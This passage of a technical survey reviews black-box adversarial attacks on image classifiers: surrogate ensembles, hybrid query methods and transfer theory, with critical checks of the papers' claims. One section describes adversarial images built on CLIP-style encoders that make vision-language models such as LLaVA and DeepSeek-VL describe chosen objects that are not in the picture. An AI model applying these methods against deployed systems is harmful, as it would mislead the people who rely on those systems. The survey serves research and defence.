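The experiments fit this. Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three surrogates at a time and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a fourth network. The table shows their results averaged over the four held-out models.

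| Success on the held-out model (%) | One step | Iterated | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 40.1 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Probabilities | 37.4 | 50.8 | 75.4 |
| Losses | 36.9 | 49.8 | 72.6 |

Averaging logits did best in all 12 individual comparisons, and averaging probabilities beat averaging losses in 11. For targeted attacks, a team in the competition described below found that averaging losses did better than averaging probabilities after the same number of iterations. In the table, the choice of what to average makes a difference of at most 8 points on average, while momentum adds 21 to 25.

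### The 2017 competition

Dong's team entered the momentum attack in a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Attackers submitted programs and could not query the defences. The organisers ran the programs on 5,000 secret images, limiting the change to each pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, chosen at random for each batch of 100. They then ran every defence on the altered images. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence on an image. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

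The momentum attack won both attack tracks. Its untargeted version, which combined eight networks by averaging their logits, scored 78.2% on average, compared with 34.6% for a one-step baseline. Against the defence that resisted it best, it succeeded on only 13.6% of images. The runner-up, which computed gradients on randomly distorted copies of each image, averaged 77.7% but scored 34.1% in its own worst case, so an attacker facing one unknown defence might well prefer it.

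The winning targeted score was 40.2%, but it is poor evidence of transfer. The team reported that their targeted examples didn't transfer at all, so they attacked several commonly used public networks. This works when a defender has built on one of those networks, as the second-placed defence had. The score probably depends heavily on how many entrants used the same networks. The overlap also raises the untargeted score, but Dong and colleagues have separate evidence from held-out models that untargeted examples transfer.

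### When surrogates disagree

A plain average can be a poor direction for every surrogate if their gradients point different ways. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, tackle this with SVRE, which borrows a method for training models on noisy batches of data. At each outer step, SVRE computes the ensemble's average gradient $\bar g$ at the current image $x$. It then makes a series of inner steps on a copy $\tilde x$, picking one surrogate $k$ at random each time and using

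$$\tilde g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla J_k(x) - \bar g\big)$$

The bracket is the amount by which surrogate $k$'s gradient differed from the average at the starting point, and subtracting it removes most of what is specific to that surrogate. At the first inner step $\tilde x = x$, so the formula gives exactly $\bar g$. After the last inner step, SVRE discards the copy and uses the accumulated inner gradients to move the real image.

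With three surrogates and momentum, SVRE raised average success on the held-out model from 84.1% to 93.6%, but it needs nine times as many gradient computations as plain averaging. When Xiong and colleagues ran plain averaging for longer to see whether it would catch up, its adversarial examples transferred less well.

AdaEA, from Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, changes the surrogates' weights at every step. (The three teams in this report whose first author is a Chen are all different.) It takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss on the others. If $s_{k,i}$ is surrogate $k$'s loss after a step along surrogate $i$'s gradient, then surrogate $i$ gets the rating

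$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

and a softmax turns the ratings into weights. Suppose that a step along A's gradient gives B half the loss that B's own step would, and that the figure for B's step on A is 0.3. With $\beta$ = 10, the value in the paper, the ratings are 5 and 3 and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. AdaEA also compares the surrogates' gradients pixel by pixel and leaves a pixel alone for that step if they clash too strongly.

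With two convolutional and two transformer surrogates on CIFAR-10, AdaEA raised the average attack success rate across eight target models from 26.6% to 45.1%. On ImageNet, the average rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of AdaEA's components, the pixel filter alone accounted for most of the gain.

The same experiments show that adding a surrogate can reduce transfer to some targets. Attacks on a plain average of three transformers fooled three transformer targets on 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a ResNet-18 to the ensemble raised success on convolutional targets from 36.7% to 43.8% but lowered it on the transformers to 54.5%. AdaEA's success rate on the transformers stayed at 73% when the ResNet was added.

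The AdaEA paper also tested SVRE. It raised the success rate by only 0.01 points on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with momentum it lowered the rate from 37.1% to 23.0%. The test used four inner steps with four surrogates and described this as the default, but Xiong and colleagues had used four steps *per surrogate*, or 16. The perturbation budget and the mix of networks also differed, so the test doesn't show that SVRE fails under the settings Xiong and colleagues used.

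The common-weakness attack, or CWA, starts from a picture of the loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, let $p_k$ be the nearest image at which the attack does best on surrogate $k$, and write the attacker's loss near it as

$$J_k(x) \approx J_k(p_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_k)^\top H_k (x - p_k)$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The attack loses little on a model if $x$ is close to $p_k$ or if the loss is flat there. CWA aims for both. To find flat regions, it first moves a short way in the direction that makes the attack *worse*, then computes the gradient there and uses it for the real step. To stay close to every surrogate's optimum, it takes small steps on the surrogates one after another and then moves the image along the total displacement. On average, this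 favours directions in which their gradients agree.

The theorem behind the second part needs a condition. It states that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \|x - p_k\|^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k$$

where $g_k$ is surrogate $k$'s gradient and $M$ is a positive constant. The left side can't be negative, but the right side is negative whenever the gradients agree on the whole, so the inequality can't hold everywhere. It makes sense where the gradients sum to zero, as they do once an unconstrained ensemble attack has settled, because the right side then equals $\frac{M}{n}\sum_k \|g_k\|^2$.

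Chen and colleagues tested CWA on 31 target models. Combined with momentum, CWA beat the averaged-logit momentum attack by 30% on the strongest defences. Another team's later tests, described below, were much less favourable.

### Making several surrogates from one

Training or storing many networks takes a lot of computing resources, so some attacks create variants of a single network. The ghost networks method randomly changes a trained network, for example by switching off some of its units, and uses a new variant at each step of the attack. LGV trains the network a little further at a high learning rate and saves versions of it along the way. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and draw them from a probability distribution. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the Bayesian attack then maximises the average loss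 over that distribution.

All three should help against an attack that exploits the exact weights of one network. But they can't add as much variety as a different architecture or training set would, since every variant starts from the same model. The CWA paper states that such variants usually make weaker surrogates than separately trained networks.

### Different surrogates at each step

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* that an attack can change surrogates between steps. Their selective ensemble attack, SEA, draws a few at random from a larger pool at each step and averages their logits. The amount of computation per step depends on how many it draws, not on the size of the pool. Momentum helps because its running total contains gradients from every surrogate used so far.

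A small test separated the effect of the total number of surrogates from the effect of the number used at each step. Using the same three surrogates at every step gave an average success rate of 30.8% against four defended models. Drawing three out of four at each step gave 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Almost all the benefit of the fourth surrogate therefore came from including it in some of the steps.

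For the main test, Yang and colleagues used a pool of 20 convolutional networks and eight targets, including two transformers and four defended models. The attacks ran for ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The table gives the average success rate of untargeted attacks, first with momentum and then with a technique that also makes the change work on shifted copies of the image. The times are for attacks on 1,000 images with momentum.

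| Attack | With momentum (%) | With shifted copies (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, same four surrogates | 72.6 | 79.0 | – |
| CWA, same four | 73.2 | 65.1 | 9.1 |
| AdaEA, same four | 73.8 | 78.3 | 88.7 |
| SVRE, same four | 79.8 | 82.5 | 36.8 |
| SEA, four drawn from 20 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 5.9 |
| Plain average, all 20 | 93.2 | 94.5 | – |

SEA draws information from 20 networks, while the methods it was compared with use only four. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has little computing time but can download models freely. It doesn't show that random selection is a better way than SVRE to combine a given set of networks, and Yang and colleagues found that adding the more complex methods to SEA improved it. They also ran those methods at default settings, some of which came from tests with other budgets and surrogates.

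Success kept rising as the pool grew from 4 to 40 surrogates, but more slowly after 20. With four surrogates per step and ten steps, an attack can use at most 40 different ones.

### From 1 to 64 surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 surrogates. They drew these from downloaded networks of 26 kinds, from AlexNet to recent transformers. The seven targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The attack was targeted, with five possible target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and used 100 images, with each pixel changed by at most 8 levels. They ran CWA for 40 steps, randomly altering the frequencies in the image before computing each gradient.

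Success rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates $T$:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling of the number of surrogates adds about the same number of points. The second surrogate therefore helps about as much as the last 32 combined, and an attacker needs much more computation to run those 32. The total gain on ordinary classifiers was more than 30 points.

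The rise is convincing, but its exact shape is less so. The mean squared errors of the fits, averaged over the targets, range from 0.0023 to 0.0040, so the fits are typically off by 5 or 6 percentage points. With 100 images, sampling error alone can be 5 points. Seven ensemble sizes are too few to tell a straight line from a gentle S-curve with that much noise.

Larger ensembles are also more likely to include a model closely related to the target. Seven of the 64 surrogates are ResNets or Wide ResNets, which are closely related to ResNeXt. A single random surrogate has an 11% chance of being one of these seven, but an ensemble of eight has a 63% chance of including at least one. These models, rather than the number of surrogates, could account for some of the rise for the ResNeXt targets. Repeating the test without them would show whether they do.

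### Gradient conflict

Liu and colleagues found that plain averaging works poorly with large ensembles. As they increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 30, the average gradient of the ordinary momentum attack shrank towards zero. They call this gradient conflict and suggest that the surrogates' gradients point in nearly random directions and cancel out. CWA and SVRE avoided the problem.

The momentum attack normalises its gradients, so their direction is a bigger problem than their shrinking size. If $T$ gradients have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with each. With 64 surrogates the cosine is 0.125, so a short step along the average helps on each surrogate only an eighth as much as an equally long step along that surrogate's own gradient.

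Liu and colleagues write that conflict eventually stops the optimisation completely, but in their own results the plain momentum attack still improved as they added surrogates, though it stayed well behind CWA and SVRE. In Yang and colleagues' easier untargeted test, plain averaging over 20 surrogates worked very well.

### Defended and multimodal targets

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six defended models, using the same surrogates. Switching to a large ensemble raised the attack's success rate by more than 20 points on two adversarially trained models, by more than 30 on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and by more than 70 on a network that removes adversarial noise from its input. They conclude that extra surrogates can "break" such defences. This claim is too strong for adversarial training in general, since both adversarially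 trained models used methods from 2016 and 2017.

Liu and colleagues also attacked three open models that describe images in words: LLaVA-v1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. GPT-4 judged an attack successful if the description included the chosen object and didn't mention noise or poor image quality. Success rates again rose with the size of the ensemble. They started similarly low for all three models but rose at very different rates, and Phi-3-vision was the most resistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on both text and images makes models more robust. But the test for success was also stricter than for classifiers, and the surrogates were all image classifiers, which are quite unlike these targets.

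Surrogates closer to the targets did help. Liu and colleagues next used 12 CLIP-style image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers that can be matched with text. They altered each image to bring its numbers closer to those of a picture of the chosen object. They also counted any description that mentioned the object as a success. On DeepSeek-VL, Llama 3.2 and Pixtral Large, success ranged from 17% to 54% with a limit of 8 levels and from 48% to 96% with a limit of 16, depending on the model and the object. They don't report how often these models mention the same objects when describing the unaltered pictures.

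### Does the theory explain the rise?

Liu and colleagues support their results with two theorems. Let $L$ be the average loss over all possible models, $x^*$ the image within the budget that minimises $L$, and $\hat x$ the image within the budget that minimises the average loss over $T$ surrogates. By Theorem 1, if the surrogates are independent random draws from the population of models, $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the extra loss $L(\hat x) - L(x^*)$ shrinks as $1/T$. This is a standard result about estimates from random samples, with models in place of data points.

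The surrogates were not chosen independently. Most were trained on the same ImageNet data, many belonged to the same families, and the researchers picked targets that differed from them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the theorems are only a sign of convergence. Sixty-four related networks may provide no more information than a much smaller number of unrelated ones.

The perturbation budget causes a second problem. The proof sets the gradient to zero at both $x^*$ and $\hat x$, which is right for a minimum inside the allowed region but not always for one at its edge. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers every surrogate's loss linearly, though at different rates. The best choice is then to brighten it by the full budget, where the gradient isn't zero. A single surrogate already gives exactly this answer, so there is no error to shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Real attacks push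 many pixels to the limit, and the proof would have to treat those pixels separately.

Theorem 2 simplifies the result by assuming that, for cross-entropy loss, the covariance of the surrogates' gradients at $x^*$ equals the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Liu and colleagues state this without proof. It resembles a well-known identity for Fisher information, which applies when one fits a probability model's parameters to data that the model itself generated. Here the image corresponds to the parameters and the surrogates to the data, but the surrogates aren't drawn from a distribution that depends on the image. The equality can fail if, for example, every surrogate is a copy of the same network. Their gradients are then identical, so the covariance is zero, but the second derivatives of $L$ can be nonzero.

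Even if the identity held, the theorem would be of little use for 64 surrogates. It gives an extra loss of about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $T$ = 64, that is 150,528/128, or about 1,176, whereas the measured losses lay between 0 and 10.

Neither theorem predicts a logarithmic rise in success, and such a rise can't continue forever. If success rose from 10% with one surrogate to 70% with 64, gaining 10 points per doubling, the formula would give 100% at 512 surrogates and an impossible 110% at 1,024. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the limit to 2 levels because success otherwise reached 100% too soon to show a trend.

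## Experiments that pair surrogate models with queries

A transfer attack cannot correct an image that fails, and a score-only search uses many of its queries on changes that do nothing. Several teams have therefore combined the two, using surrogates to choose what to try and the target's scores to decide what to keep. The surrogate can supply an image to start from, a direction to move in, an order for trying the pixels, or a small set of images to search.

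### Why a weak guide helps

It may seem odd that surrogates help a search at all, since Liu and colleagues measured cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of ImageNet networks. But an attacker without a surrogate starts with something worse. As with NES, $n$ random directions among $D$ input values give a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/D}$, so matching a surrogate whose cosine is $c$ takes about

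$$n = c^2 D$$

directions. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a cosine of 0.03, that is 135 directions, or 270 queries at two per direction. The surrogate's gradient costs no queries. On some images its cosine with the target's gradient will be zero or negative, and the attacker needs the target's scores to notice.

The advantage shrinks with the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so a cosine of 0.03 is worth about three random directions. This may be why Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, gave up on surrogate gradients after finding them nearly perpendicular to the target's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. (Suya also led the *SoK* survey.)

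### Starting from a failed transfer

Some experiments used surrogate models to choose the starting point for a search. The attacker builds an adversarial example on an ensemble of surrogates and sends it to the target. If it fails to fool the target, a search that uses only the target's output probabilities continues from that image. The perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original image.

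In targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that uses fewer queries, needed 1,203 queries per success when it started from the original images and 276 when it started from adversarial examples made on a surrogate model. Both figures include queries spent on failed attacks. Much of the reduction came from the 63.6% of images whose surrogate-made examples fooled the network immediately. For the remaining images, queries per success still fell from 2,143 to 781, so an example that fails to transfer is usually closer to a successful attack than the original image is.

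On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the images transferred, and the query savings were smaller, at 32% for AutoZOOM and 23% for NES. The paper's text reports savings of a third or more for every ordinary network, which doesn't match these figures. An attacker who needs only a few successes can save more by choosing which images to attack first. Suya and colleagues needed over 70% fewer queries to get 10 successes from 100 ImageNet images this way than by attacking them in random order.

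### Following the surrogate's gradient

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argue that earlier attacks trusted surrogate gradients too little. One of these was P-RGF, from *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), which tilts its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. As *Back in Black* (2021) explains, P-RGF first spends queries on estimating how well the two gradients align. Lord and colleagues' attack, GFCS ("gradient first, coimage second"), just tries the surrogate's gradient:

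1. Move the image an $L_2$ distance of 2 along the surrogate's margin-loss gradient, pull it back inside the budget if necessary, and query the target.
2. If the target's margin doesn't fall, try the opposite direction, and then do the same with any other surrogates.
3. If nothing has worked, try gradients of random mixtures of a surrogate's class scores until one lowers the margin. Then return to step 1.

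In a linear approximation of the surrogate near the current image, the coimage is the set of directions that affect the outputs. For an ImageNet network it has at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, so even the fallback searches a far smaller space than pixel space.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 correctly classified images per target, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The median query count was 6 on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3, and at least 98.6% of the attacks succeeded on each. P-RGF's median on VGG-16 was 128, or 48 after Lord and colleagues changed its settings. The attacks had a generous budget, an $L_2$ change of about 12 for a 224 by 224 image, which six steps in a straight line would use up.

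Without the fallback, the success rate fell to 58.6%, 75.9% and 38.3% on the three targets. With four surrogates and no fallback, the rate was 98.7%, 96.5% and 80.2%, so additional surrogates often make the fallback unnecessary. Targeted attacks relied on the fallback more and needed it at some point for over half of the images.

Lord and colleagues tested whether a fixed list of good directions would work as well as the surrogate's gradients. They collected many adversarial examples, extracted their main directions, and ran SimBA along those. This worked about as well as SimBA with low-frequency waves and was far less efficient than GFCS. Most of the surrogate's value must therefore come from computing a new gradient at each image.

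*Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* argues that a local gradient carries too little information, and uses the surrogate's whole loss function as an initial estimate of the target's. This claim is hard to reconcile with median query counts of 4 to 18, though it may hold for tighter query budgets or less similar networks.

### Searching over ensemble weights

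BASES, from Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, doesn't search over pixels at all. It searches over the weights of the surrogates in an ensemble, so with 20 surrogates it has only 20 numbers to adjust. For a targeted attack:

1. Give every surrogate the same weight, here 1/20 or 0.05.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, and send the resulting image to the target. Stop if it gives the wanted class.
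3. Pick one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and another with it lowered by 0.005, and rescale both so that the weights sum to one.
4. Build an image from each set of weights and query the target with both.
5. Keep the weights and image that gave the lower target loss, move to the next surrogate, and repeat from step 3.

As printed, step 5 compares the two new images only with each other. If both are worse than the previous image, the attack still keeps the better new one, so the target's loss can rise.

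Cai and colleagues used 1,000 images and target classes from the NIPS 2017 competition, allowed changes of up to 16 levels, and stopped after 50 queries. The table compares BASES with GFCS, which used the same 20 surrogates and up to 500 queries. The last column shows a hybrid attack that starts from the same equal-weight image as BASES and continues with the Square Attack, also for up to 500 queries.

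| Target | BASES: success, mean queries | GFCS: success, mean queries | Hybrid: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 89.1%, 101 | 64.7%, 34.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 95.2%, 76 | 83.8%, 24.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 | 92.9%, 86 | 84.3%, 24.7 |

The hybrid attack's mean query counts include only successful attacks. If the other attacks' means do too, counting each failure as using the attack's full query limit gives means on VGG-19 of about 5 queries for BASES and 145 for GFCS, so GFCS still uses nearly 30 times as many.

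Much of this success comes from ordinary transfer. On DenseNet-121, the first image succeeded 75.5% of the time, before any search. The ensemble contained two other DenseNets, two VGG networks and a larger ResNeXt, so it included a model from the same family as each of the three targets. The later queries also help. On the DenseNet-121 images that failed at first, the Square Attack succeeded on 33.9%, while BASES must have succeeded on about 98% to reach its total.

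It is less clear that the search over weights explains the success of BASES. In 50 queries, BASES can complete 24 rounds, so it adjusts each weight about once, by a tenth of its value. Each round also appears to start from the previous round's image, which gives the ensemble attack another ten steps, or 240 in all. Those extra steps might have improved transfer even with equal weights. Cai and colleagues found that results hardly changed when they varied the size of the weight adjustments from 0.001 to 0.02, as one would expect if the weights mattered little.

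In another test that supports the same conclusion, they saved the images from a search that used VGG-19's scores and tried them in order on six other networks, looking only at the predicted labels. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on five of the networks. On the sixth, a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16), the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% as they tried the later ones, even though the search had never used that network's scores. Running the ensemble attack for longer with equal weights, and querying after every ten steps, would show how much changing the weights helps.

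Keeping the query count low requires extra computing time. Generating one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Trying pixels in a surrogate's order

*GreedyPixel*, which appeared in 2025 and has a 2026 revision, goes back to testing pixels one at a time, as the 2016 local search did. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate, adds up its absolute values over each pixel's three colours, and sorts the pixels from the largest total to the smallest. Then, for each pixel in turn:

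1. Remove any earlier change to that pixel.
2. Query the target with all eight combinations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ for red, green and blue.
3. Keep the best combination if it gives a lower margin than the image had before step 1. Otherwise restore the pixel.
4. Stop if the margin is below zero.

After the last pixel, the attack starts another pass. A full pass over an image of height $H$ and width $W$ takes $8HW$ queries. The main tests allowed 20,000 queries.

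| Image size | Pixels | Queries for one pass | What 20,000 queries cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 2.4 passes |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 2,500 pixels (61%) |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 2,500 pixels (5%) |

GreedyPixel probably needs fewer than eight queries per pixel. For changes of a few brightness levels, the three colours should affect the output almost independently, so three queries, one per colour, would be enough to find the best sign for each. The surrogate's gradient also predicts the signs, but GreedyPixel uses it only to choose the order of the pixels.

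The untargeted tests used 1,000 images per dataset and a limit of 4 levels, a quarter of the limit in the BASES tests. The CIFAR-10 target was a WideResNet, and the other three targets were ImageNet networks.

| Target | GreedyPixel: success, mean queries | Best rival with queries: success, mean queries | Best transfer-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100%, 1,997 | MCG: 99.5%, 745 | 12.2% |
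| ResNet-50 | 60.0%, 13,152 | GFCS: 42.2%, 12,217 | 19.5% |
| ViT-Base | 37.8%, 16,096 | GFCS: 24.0%, 15,769 | 9.0% |
| VGG-19 | 84.7%, 6,662 | GFCS: 71.5%, 6,198 | 48.4% |

MCG uses a pretrained neural network to generate adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it performed almost as well as GreedyPixel with far fewer than half the queries.

The ImageNet means need unpacking. GreedyPixel's results at other query limits add up only if failed images count at the limit. On ResNet-50, the 40% of attacks that failed therefore contribute 8,000 to the mean of 13,152, and the successes averaged

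$$\frac{13{,}152 - 0.4 \times 20{,}000}{0.6} \approx 8{,}600$$

queries. If the GFCS mean follows the same rule, its successes averaged only about 1,600. So GFCS is probably several times faster on the images it can solve, and GreedyPixel solves more of them by searching on. With a limit of 100,000 queries, GreedyPixel's success on ResNet-50 rose to 98.1%.

The choice of surrogates also favoured GreedyPixel, because the surrogates were adversarially trained and these targets were not, and GFCS depends far more on the surrogate's gradient than GreedyPixel does. The comparison also leaves out BASES and the Square Attack. Running the Square Attack on ImageNet pictures with the same limit of 4 levels would have been a natural test of whether changing single pixels is worth the queries it takes.

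The surrogate's pixel order adds little. Success on ResNet-50 was 54.9% with a random order, 60.0% with the surrogate's order, and 86.1% with an order based on the target's own gradient. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's order took only 10% fewer queries than a random one. Most of GreedyPixel's success therefore comes from testing the target thoroughly. An ordinary surrogate might have given a better order for these ordinary targets, but the experiments used random orders in its place.

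GreedyPixel's changes are subtle. In one study, 30 viewers judged 49 of its 50 ImageNet pictures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 43 of 50 for GFCS. Without a limit on the size of each change, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of the images against ResNet-50, using a mean of 980 queries, but viewers noticed the change in 30 of 50 pictures.

### Does one pass reach a minimum?

*GreedyPixel* also claims that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further, which would make the image a coordinate-wise minimum. The attack accepts only changes that lower the margin, so the margin can't rise if the target returns consistent scores. But one pass may not reach a coordinate-wise minimum, because after a later pixel changes, the choice made for an earlier pixel may no longer be the best one.

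Two grey pixels are enough to show this. Let $a$ and $b$ be their changes in units of $\epsilon$, each starting at 0, and suppose that the target's margin is

$$m(a,b) = 1 - 0.1a - 0.4b + 0.3ab$$

The last term makes the pixels interact.

| Step | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $m(0,0) = 1.0$ | – |
| First pixel | $m(1,0) = 0.9$, $m(-1,0) = 1.1$ | $a = 1$ |
| Second pixel | $m(1,1) = 0.8$, $m(1,-1) = 1.0$ | $b = 1$ |
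| First pixel again | $m(-1,1) = 0.4$ | $a = -1$ |

The pass ends after the second pixel with a margin of 0.8. Flipping only the first pixel would then halve the margin, so the claim is false. The first choice stopped being right when $b$ changed from 0 to 1.

If the attack makes a full pass without accepting any change, it has tried changing every pixel in the final image, so that image is a coordinate-wise minimum of the margin. With a fixed order and no query limit, the attack must eventually succeed or make such a pass. Each pixel has only nine possible states, so there are finitely many images, and the attack can never return to an earlier one because every accepted change lowers the margin.

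Even then, a coordinate-wise minimum may be far from the best image. Suppose the margin is 0.8 now, would be 1.0 if either of two pixels were flipped alone, and would be −0.2 if both were. GreedyPixel would stay at 0.8, even though flipping both pixels together would succeed. *GreedyPixel* says that the attack avoids the local minima that trap gradient methods, but it can still get stuck in coordinate-wise minima like this one.

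None of this affects the measured success rates. On 224 by 224 images, 20,000 queries are far too few for a full pass over the pixels, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded after about 250 pixels on average, a quarter of a pass.

### Guided populations and guided squares

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) compares two ways of using a surrogate. Its TGEA attack is an evolutionary search, like the one-pixel attack, but it starts with images that already fool the surrogate instead of random ones. The attacker makes these images either with standard white-box attacks or by evolving them on the surrogate first. (The PRISM attack in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) is unrelated.)

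Their other attack, SGSA, is a guided form of the Square Attack. According to Ntais and Avgerinos's code documentation, it uses the surrogate's gradients to map sensitive regions and places squares there more often. It uses smaller squares in more sensitive regions and goes back to random placement if the map isn't helping.

SGSA and TGEA needed 30% to 60% fewer queries than searches without a surrogate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SGSA used the fewest queries, and TGEA had the highest success rates. The same percentage reduction saves far fewer queries when the search without a surrogate already needs few. For example, halving the Square Attack's mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50 would save about 36.

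### When surrogate and target differ

The hybrid tests on CIFAR-10 show how much a mismatch between surrogate and target can reduce the number of queries saved. Suya and colleagues attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates against each. They measured the reduction in queries relative to starting from the original image.

| Target and measure | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
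|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: transferred at once | 63.6% | 18.4% |
| Ordinary: queries saved, AutoZOOM | 77.1% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary: queries saved, NES | 68.9% | 31.2% |
| Adversarially trained: transferred at once | 10.1% | 40.7% |
| Adversarially trained: queries saved, AutoZOOM | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Adversarially trained: queries saved, NES | 0.7% | 32.1% |

The attacks on the ordinary network were targeted and those on the adversarially trained network were untargeted, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The adversarially trained surrogates were also much deeper than the ordinary ones, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the better kind of surrogate changes with the target, as expected if matching the target's training matters more than the surrogates' general quality. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't tell which kind of surrogate to use.

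The hybrid attack was nearly useless on the adversarially trained network because the surrogate was a poor match for the target, but it did no worse than an unguided search. The search can move away from a bad starting point, just as GreedyPixel can still find useful pixels in a bad order. GFCS has less freedom because even its fallback directions come from the surrogate. GFCS was still the most efficient attack that Lord and colleagues tried on an adversarially trained Inception v3, but that network was trained using only one-step attacks, a weak form of the defence.

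BASES is the most restricted of these methods because it can send only images that its ensemble produces. If none of them fools the target, more queries won't help. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a diverse ensemble. The 63% on ViT-L-16 may reflect this limit, even though the ensemble included a smaller transformer of the same kind. However, VGG-19's scores guided that search, and scores from ViT-L-16 itself might have led to better images, so the result isn't a full test of the limit.

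## Proofs about when adversarial examples transfer

Without the target's scores, an attack depends entirely on its surrogates, so several teams have tried to prove when they are good enough.

### How much of a white-box attack survives

A small step raises the target's loss by about the dot product of the step with the target's gradient $g_t$. For a step of $L_2$ length $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, this is $r\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues compare this with a white-box attack, which moves along $g_t$ itself and gains $r\,\|g_t\|$. The ratio of the two gains is $\cos\theta$, so the gradient alignment is the fraction of the white-box gain that the transferred attack achieves. If the target's gradient has length 2, a step of 0.5 raises its loss by about 1 in a white-box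 attack and by about 0.3 with a surrogate whose alignment is 0.3.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the fraction of the gain that transfers depends instead on the signs of the two gradients. If the signs agree on entries that make up a share $p$ of the target gradient's $L_1$ norm, the fraction is $2p - 1$. With $p = 0.51$, for example, 2% of the gain transfers.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The formula helps explain why untargeted examples transferred 80% of the time in the 2016 ImageNet experiment, even though the average cosines between models' gradients were only 0.01 to 0.04. Those cosines are small but much larger than chance would produce. With 150,528 input values, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 with a given gradient, which is the simplest case of a result in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). Random cosines are also negative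 as often as positive, so their average over 100 images would be nearer 0.0003.

They were also enough, because the steps were so long. A root-mean-square change of 23 levels has an $L_2$ length of $\frac{23}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 35$ on the 0–1 scale. Suppose the target's decision boundary lies 0.35 away along the target's own gradient (an illustrative figure). If the target were linear, the surrogate's step would carry the image $35\cos\theta$ towards that boundary, and a cosine of 0.01 would get it there. Smaller changes need better alignment:

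| Change to the image | $L_2$ length | Cosine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of 23 levels | 35 | 0.010 |
| Every value by 16 levels | 24 | 0.014 |
| Every value by 4 levels | 6.1 | 0.058 |

At a limit of 4 levels, the cosine needed is higher than every measured average. This fits later tests in which transfer dropped sharply at that limit, although those tests used other networks.

The weak point is the assumption of linearity. A step of 35 is long, and Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for long steps only if the classifier has little curvature. If the gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the formula can be wrong by up to $\beta r^2/2$, so it guarantees a rise in loss only when

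$$\beta r < 2\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

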